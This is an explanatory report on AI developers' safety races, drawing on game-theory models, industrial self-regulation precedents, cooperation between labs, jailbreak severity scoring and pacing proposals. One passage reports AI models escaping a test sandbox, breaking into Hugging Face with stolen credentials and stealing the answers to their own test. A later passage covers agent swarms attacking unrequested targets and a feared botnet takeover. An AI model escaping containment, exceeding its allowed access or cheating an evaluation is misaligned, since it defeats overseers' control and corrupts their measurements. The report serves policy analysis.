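In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Each extra win is worth s × e more to the team than a rival's win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins now carry slightly more risk. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = µ/(e × n), or full safety if that value exceeds 1.

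With two teams, µ = 1.5 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. If there are only two teams and their enmity is halved, it falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. Their formulas give these results for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
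|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the second team from trying to overtake it. That level equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster.

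Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. The winner of a large race is then unlikely to be weak, so it has little reason to cut safety. At e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

Later work qualified the finding about information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) found that learning about rivals' capabilities has two opposing effects. An earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability and more when they discover they are close. By that reasoning, openness about capabilities would be riskiest among developers whose models are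 about equally good.

This result differs from that of the repeated game, in which secrecy made cooperation harder, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level only once. They use what they learn about a rival to decide how hard to race, and they have no later round in which to reward or punish anyone. In the repeated game, the useful information is whether the rival took the precaution. An outside evaluator could in principle confirm that each developer had run a certain test without revealing how capable its model was. This is impossible if the practice is to limit the pace of progress, because a developer's capabilities are then the evidence of whether it complied.

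### When danger leads to restraint

Newer models let developers watch and respond to each other. In the one that Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, built, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on how large that risk is:

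- *Low risk.* Lasting restraint is impossible, because either firm would gain by racing.
- *Intermediate risk.* Racing and restraint are both stable.
- *High risk.* Restraint is stable and constant racing is not, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

The boundaries depend on three numbers: how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), how strongly a rival's progress lowers it (β), and how fast safety advances compared with full speed (g). The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, which makes restraint easier to sustain.

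One example in the paper uses those numbers and a risk of 0.9, in the intermediate range. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down temporarily while its rival keeps racing. Both firms would prefer to slow down together, but the 1.5 percent difference is enough to keep the leader from slowing down alone.

Permanent retaliation can sustain restraint in this model too, as long as both firms prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lasting lead internally before its rival sees the new model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators such as METR within the firms could shorten this delay. A shorter delay helps only at some intermediate levels of risk. No amount of transparency produces restraint when the risk is low, and restraint is possible even with long delays when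 the risk is high.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which a firm that stops developing can't start again, and each firm suspects its rival might never stop. With little trust, both race until disaster. With more trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With a great deal of trust, two rational firms almost never race forever. In the middle case, quicker detection can initially make things worse, because each firm would rather wait until it sees the other stop. This is an argument for having rivals adopt a practice on the same day.

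It is hard to tell which of these situations AI developers are in. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. If they meant this, they need only assurance that the others would pause. But a company in a true prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to believe that it would pause if they did.

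Models also differ on whether greater danger makes cooperation more likely. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which two rivals deploy a dangerous system, because the winner still takes everything. The model assumes two identical players and a fixed rate of learning about safety, so it leaves out much of what could make restraint attractive. Its result is still a good reason not to assume that frightened companies will cooperate.

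Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. Past a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate the size of these effects for three labs. If the labs race, they would get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. If only one lab followed the rule, its rivals would slow down only partly. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, instead of 5 percent, would reduce the chance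 only to about 54 percent, because the labs would still race. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are illustrations of the mechanism, not predictions.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. The unsafe choice also gave a larger immediate reward, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

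The researchers had predicted that people would act more safely when the maximum was higher, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 percent. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so or when they were falling behind. The participants were individuals who risked only their own winnings, but the results fit the theory in one respect, since people seemed to match their opponent's choice about safety instead of deciding independently.

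A leader might therefore have to give a lagging rival a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes.

### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

The US chemical industry created the Responsible Care program in October 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990, and that most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Careless companies therefore hurt the reputation of careful ones. Jennifer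 Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, found that such codes appear in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the program a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and moved at its own pace. Companies assessed themselves once a year, and no outside party had to check the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

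King and Lenox tracked toxic emissions at about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each chemical's toxicity and each plant's size and products. Companies that joined the program tended to be larger and better known, and they polluted more than others in the same line of business. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than nonmembers.

That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start. The evidence suggests that the program produced no visible extra improvement, but it doesn't show that the program made members worse. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, still fell by nearly half over the period.

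Lenox (2004) identifies three hazards of industry self-regulation programs in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*. Poor performers may join to avoid scrutiny, members may not do the work they promised, and other companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. Companies can do all three more easily when outsiders can't tell members apart.

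American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. It inspects plants and spreads good practice among its members. It can also take its concerns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which is a much stronger sanction. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

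Only the nuclear program had sanctions, partly because antitrust rules limited the penalties that chemical companies could jointly impose on a competitor. Executives of the chemical companies also sat on the board of their association, which had long existed to protect its members from regulation. The companies mainly wanted to protect their reputation, which a program could improve without reducing pollution. The nuclear institute didn't have to punish anyone itself because it could rely on a public body with the legal power to do so.

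The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited competition between them, so an operator lost less business by being careful. Because the two cases differ in so many ways, comparing them can't isolate the effect of sanctions, although Askell and colleagues also think the regulator's role may explain the institute's success.

By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports that a federal study credited King and Lenox's research with helping improve Responsible Care. It adds that effective programs rely on pressure from governments or outside organizations, and often on third-party checks.

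Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, but they compete at least as hard as chemical companies. Their safety frameworks resemble the early Responsible Care codes because each company sets its own thresholds. The EU AI Office's power to order a model off the market is comparable to the sanctions nuclear operators face, if the office is willing to use it. California's $1 million fine is probably far less than a leading developer could gain by releasing a model early. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was certainly costly, but a sanction that companies can't predict gives them little guidance about which practice to adopt.

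### The conditions

Competing developers are more likely to adopt the same safety practice when these conditions hold:

1. **Observable conduct.** Rivals or a trusted outsider can quickly tell who has adopted the practice. Anyone can read a published safety framework, but few people can see how well a company guards its model weights.
2. **Shared harm.** One company's accident damages the others, through a disaster, a loss of public trust or a harsh new law.
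3. **Few players.** A small group can watch its members more easily, and each member has less reason to race.
4. **Low cost.** The practice takes little money and, above all, little time. In the worked game, a precaution that was cheaper by more than 2 would need no agreement at all.
5. **A credible sanction.** Skipping the practice costs more than it gains, and somebody outside the group is able and willing to impose that cost.

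## What have competing developers managed to coordinate on?

Competing AI developers have agreed to warn each other about threats, tested each other's models, and started work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. None of this required a company to delay a product. In the fall of 2026, leading American developers also reportedly paused research into breaking encryption because the National Security Agency asked them to. That would be a much larger concession, but the companies have confirmed only part of this account.

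### Warnings between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023, days after they signed the White House commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. xAI and the leading Chinese developers were not members at the time.

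A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a company that shares a warning about one loses little and may get a useful warning back. News of a dangerous capability is more sensitive because rivals can also learn from it how far the company's research has advanced. The exchanges are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how often members share the more sensitive information, or whether a warning from one member has ever led another to change a model.

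Developers have also issued joint public warnings. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about AI-enabled hacking, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They wrote that organizations had only months to prepare and called for "collective action" to protect hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure. Signing such a letter requires almost nothing of an AI developer, and several signatories sell security products.

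### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, hoping to find problems their own tests had missed. Both published their results on August 27, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). The companies looked for made-up facts and for misalignment, meaning behavior that a model's developers don't want. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other's tests.

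OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. The exercise seems to have been serious and not just for publicity, since Anthropic announced a result that favored a competitor.

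Their cooperation on safety evaluations also survived a commercial dispute. That August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use the model for safety evaluations.

The tests could do little to change what either company released, because every model involved was already on sale. Neither company had promised to fix what the other found. Testing an unreleased model would be more useful for safety, but it would also reveal the model to a competitor and could delay its launch. Google, Meta and xAI did not take part.

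### A common scale for jailbreaks

The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed a jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found in Fable 5, and there was no agreed way to rate its severity. On June 30, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. Under the proposal, developers would score each jailbreak on four criteria. Capability gain and breadth cover what an attacker obtains, while ease of weaponization and discoverability cover how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

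Anthropic did not publish a score for Amazon's finding, but its account of the episode contains enough detail to attempt one.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding, on Anthropic's account | How a critic could score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The user can do far more than with widely available tools | Low: weaker models could do the same | Higher, if the technique could unlock tasks that Amazon didn't try |
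| Breadth | One technique works for many tasks or targets | Low: it allowed one kind of behavior, routine defensive work | Higher: it found several vulnerabilities and once produced an exploit demonstration |
| Ease of weaponization | An attacker needs only a prompt or two and little skill | Unclear: Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it took | Higher, because a demonstration is a step toward an attack |
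| Discoverability | The technique is easy to find or already public | Probably low: specialist researchers found it | Higher, if ordinary users could come across it by accident |

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on capability gain, because all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. However, the tests covered only the outputs in Amazon's report.

The breadth score depends on how one reads the draft. Anthropic defines breadth as the number of distinct offensive tasks for which a jailbreak works, but adds that a technique should score high if it works for several targets. Amazon's technique mostly did one task, finding vulnerabilities, so a company could defend a low score. But it found more than one vulnerability, and a regulator could defend a higher score by counting each as a target.

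The June draft also doesn't explain how to combine the four scores, and a simple average could mislead. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5. A jailbreak that unlocks nothing new but is easy to use and widely known might score 1, 1, 5 and 5, for an average of 3. A jailbreak that gives experts a powerful new ability against one kind of target, but takes great skill and is known to very few, might score 5, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of only 2, even though it is more dangerous. A better rule would probably check capability gain first and count the other criteria only if the jailbreak gives an attacker something new.

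Another weakness of capability gain is that the draft compares a jailbreak with whatever tools are widely available at the time. As weaker and open models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, even if attackers have become more dangerous overall. This comparison is sensible for deciding which flaw to fix first, but less so for deciding whether an industry's models are safe. It resembles the clauses in developers' safety frameworks that relax a safeguard once a rival sells the same ability without one.

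Anthropic attached its own promises to the draft. It will start deploying preliminary defenses as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, such as one criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and it opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

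These promises bind only Anthropic. Its announcement described the scale as a work in progress and did not commit Amazon, Microsoft or Google to any particular response to a given score. Of the three, only Google is one of Anthropic's main competitors in frontier models. Anthropic did not name OpenAI, Meta or xAI as partners, but it invited other model developers to join.

A common scale would benefit its authors as well as the public. If one had existed in early June, Anthropic could have pointed to a low score for Amazon's finding and argued that the government had no reason to act. Amazon's involvement makes the draft more credible because its researchers reported the jailbreak, but Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. Regulators would have more reason to trust the scores if someone with no stake in the model assigned them.

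### What developers told the government about encryption

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three developers privately told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption, which keeps bank logins, messages and other data private. The developers were Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. They had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The private conversations had been going on since the summer.

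On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the White House's cyber office and CISA, the federal agency for civilian cybersecurity, publicly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use," according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers.

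Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a statement the same day supporting a faster move, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto). Meta and xAI were not among the eight, though they may not have been invited. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal," according to *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026).

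Neither the government nor the companies said which systems were affected, and people online speculated that online banking could fail within weeks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure process "messy and confusing." One cause was that Anthropic had also published research on possible weaknesses in two of the new post-quantum methods. Readers had to separate that work on the replacements from the secret findings about systems already in use.

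On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's published papers.

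The joint statement also describes changes in conduct:

- Both companies have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They will not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.
- Both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These cover the models that their own staff use as well as those they sell.
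- Both will move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The two companies cooperated unusually closely for competitors seeking the same customers. They gave the same account, accepted the same restrictions, and set the same date for their own upgrades.

### Did the developers pause their research?

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause or mention a request for one. Reports of a pause come from unnamed people. The most detailed is Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two sources.

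| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Developers found weaknesses and reported them | Anthropic, OpenAI and three government bodies, publicly |
| Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access and are adding safeguards | Their joint statement |
| The NSA asked developers to pause research | Unnamed sources |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused | Two unnamed sources; Axios reported that it was unclear whether all did |
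| The NSA is considering rules for future research | The same two unnamed sources |

Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had been on hold since October and that Google's cryptography research nearly stopped in November. The Information had reported that OpenAI also paused work on potential breakthroughs. VandeHei, writing on the same day as Reuters, was less certain that every company had complied. The public record therefore doesn't establish whether all the developers paused, or whether those that paused stopped the same work.

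The NSA replied on December 8 that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports," and was instead helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, points out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Officials could have asked for a pause in one sensitive field and still believed that they were not slowing technology in general.

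Sam Altman came closest to confirming the government's role. In a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how companies conduct it and who sees the results. He did not say what the government had decided. The safeguards on internal models also suggest a government role, because a company that stops its own models from helping to develop attacks has limited that research, even if it describes the change differently.

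But Anthropic and OpenAI also argued against restrictions. In the joint statement they defended testing their models' code-breaking abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If Reuters' sources are right, both companies had partly stopped the research they were defending.

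Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, makes a stronger version of this objection. He told Reuters that foreign AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not, and that nobody can keep "a monopoly over math." In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he argues that the government should brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST, the civilian standards body, should lead instead of the NSA.

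His objection is persuasive if the aim is to stop other countries from ever finding the weaknesses. But intelligence officials reportedly also feared that China could steal the American companies' work. A pause could help with that, because spies can't steal results that nobody has produced. It would work best as a short measure while companies improve their security and their customers upgrade their encryption.

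The rules under consideration would last longer. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see significant findings first. Developers might also have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not determine whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. The United States rarely uses clearances to restrict theoretical science, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers, some of whom could lose access to their own work.

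One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. This comparison exaggerates the competitive loss. The 90-day estimate is for the models' overall abilities, while Anthropic was reportedly holding back one field of research. It also released new general-purpose models in November.

### What made cooperation possible

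In the publicly known cases, companies gave up very little that customers would pay for. OpenAI and Anthropic tested models they had already released, and members of the Frontier Model Forum can exchange warnings without changing a launch date. The jailbreak scale might speed up releases, because governments would have less reason to intervene over a minor flaw. In game theory terms, these are mostly easy cases, because a company loses little if its rivals don't reciprocate.

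The companies also faced a threat from hackers, spies and people who trade jailbreaks. These outsiders can harm every developer and its customers, so helping a rival defend itself doesn't simply give the rival an advantage. The companies have much less reason to cooperate when the danger comes from their own race to build stronger models, because each would have to give up some progress.

The cryptography pause, if it happened, is harder to explain only by how little the companies gave up. Researchers had to stop promising work, and Reuters' sources described frustration among them. But the NSA could make the same request of every leading American developer, so none had to negotiate with its rivals or rely on their assurances. The companies had also seen in June how quickly an informal request could become an order. Cryptography research is also a small part of their business, and the NSA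 has its own code-breakers, which makes it unusually well placed to judge the results.

Even with this help, the companies don't appear to have acted together. Anthropic reportedly held back in October and Google in November, so at least one company seems to have stopped without waiting for all the others. Each may have been responding mainly to the government, or Anthropic may have considered the findings dangerous enough to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. These explanations have different implications for future cooperation, and the available reports aren't enough to tell which is correct.

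The known cases may also misrepresent how often developers cooperate. Companies like to announce successful partnerships and have little reason to publicize failed ones, which makes cooperation look easier than it is. But the encryption talks stayed secret for months, so there may be other restrictions the public hasn't heard of. VandeHei reports, without naming the models, that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased ones.

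On September 9, 2026, OpenAI offered to develop voluntary standards with other leading labs, "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The first standards would cover how developers monitor their own models. Developers would watch for models that break their instructions or boundaries, including during internal use, and report serious incidents. OpenAI also wants the law to require developers to notify any organization whose systems a model breaks into during development or testing.

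Monitoring takes staff and computing power and can uncover embarrassing incidents, so it puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, though a smaller one than delaying a model would. OpenAI had already begun monitoring the full record of Astra's work, including its reasoning, and requiring an alignment test before wider internal use. A standard based on those practices would require less new work from OpenAI than from a rival that had yet to build them, much as the jailbreak scale would have favored Anthropic in June. Rivals will have to decide whether the proposal is a fair common rule or one written around OpenAI's existing system.

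## Why have the leading developers not agreed to slow down together?

By December 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for limits on how fast or how far AI could advance, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk had backed the general idea. But the companies had not agreed to slow down. The one document that all four signed, a White House accord in September, covers safety controls but does not limit the speed of development. OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some work, but at different times. They favor different limits, nobody can yet verify a slowdown at every company, and the US government has left the industry to regulate itself.

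### From a staff statement to a White House accord

Most proposals for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, respond to recursive self-improvement. This is when AI systems take over designing and training their successors, so each generation may arrive faster than the last. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic published research in June 2026 arguing that Claude already wrote the large majority of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that the world had no tools for pacing the acceleration.

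The next month, OpenAI disclosed an incident that made the worry concrete. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had put on general release that month, and a stronger research prototype had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for tests. They found a previously unknown software vulnerability that let them reach the open internet, then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

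On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. That helps explain how so many rivals could sign, since a company gives up nothing until somebody uses that option.

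Amodei went further on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason for pacing was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, and he linked to accounts of this from both Anthropic and OpenAI. His second reason was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

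He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, similar to an employee's, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei wrote that the second required the whole industry, and that some useful forms of it were "legally challenging" without government support.

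He also tried to answer an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

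*AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed with Amodei within hours and that Hassabis and Musk supported the general direction. But none of them had to commit to specific figures, dates or inspections, so their replies don't show that they would have accepted the same terms.

### What the accord contains

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that a developer should set up:

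- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text notes that lawmakers might eventually write the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

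None of the four layers limits how fast a developer may proceed, but they could make a later slowdown easier. An outside auditor who already knows a company's controls would be well placed to confirm that the company had stopped a particular activity.

Little has visibly followed the accord. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The government's Super Intelligence Force cited the accord in October when it told companies to report incidents, but did not explain how it would enforce that demand. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic had promised to do so before the accord, so this is weak evidence that the accord changed anything.

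### A waiting period or a ceiling

On November 30, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed proposal. Amodei asked Congress for a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen. Altman and Brockman instead proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. A developer would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit.

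| | Amodei's waiting period | Altman and Brockman's limits |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | A developer finishes a new model | A model approaches an agreed level of ability |
| What the developer can't do | Use the new model to build its successor | Go beyond that level |
| When it ends | After 60 to 90 days | When the developer proves its safeguards |
| Who would impose it | Congress | The labs, by agreement |

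The waiting period would delay progress by less than its full length, because researchers could keep working with older models. Suppose the next model takes 120 days of research with the new model's help, and research goes half as fast with the old model. During a 90-day wait, the staff complete 45 days' worth of that research. They need another 75 days afterward, so the next model arrives after 165 days, 45 days later than it would have without the wait.

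If the new model made research ten times as fast as the old one did, the same 90-day wait would cause a delay of 81 days. The rule would therefore slow research only slightly while AI gives modest help, and much more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants a way to slow it. If older models contributed almost nothing, the wait would limit developers to about four generations of models a year.

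A waiting period also requires only a record of when the developer finished a model and how the developer used it, not a measure of the model's intelligence. Its main weakness is that it ends on schedule whether or not testers have found a problem. To address this, Amodei would also let the government block training or releases. Developers might also argue about which updates count as a new model.

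OpenAI's limits could be much stricter because they could last as long as the safeguards remain inadequate. Altman and Brockman worry that even perfectly aligned AI might escape control if it were "vastly beyond our understanding," so more time for alignment work wouldn't resolve their concern. Pachocki was blunter in an interview published on December 7, saying, "We must establish a stopping point" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Amodei, in contrast, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely.

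A developer could accept both rules, so the difference between them needn't prevent a deal. But a ceiling on a model's ability works only if rivals can agree on how to measure that ability.

### The dispute over perplexity

Pachocki proposed a measure on November 22. Developers begin by pretraining a language model to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model's predictions of the next word fragment are. A perplexity of 2 means that they are as uncertain, on average, as a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

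OpenAI has tracked this figure privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity, which is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between, fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would not cross a first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor AI behavior.

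The EU and California use computing power to decide which models their laws cover. A limit based on loss would capture progress that a limit on computing power would miss, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same computing power. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus making this point, though Tenobrus doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

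Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The Japanese site oaoage lists them in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

His first objection is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful outputs. Anthropic scored several OpenAI models on its own index of overall capability:

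| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

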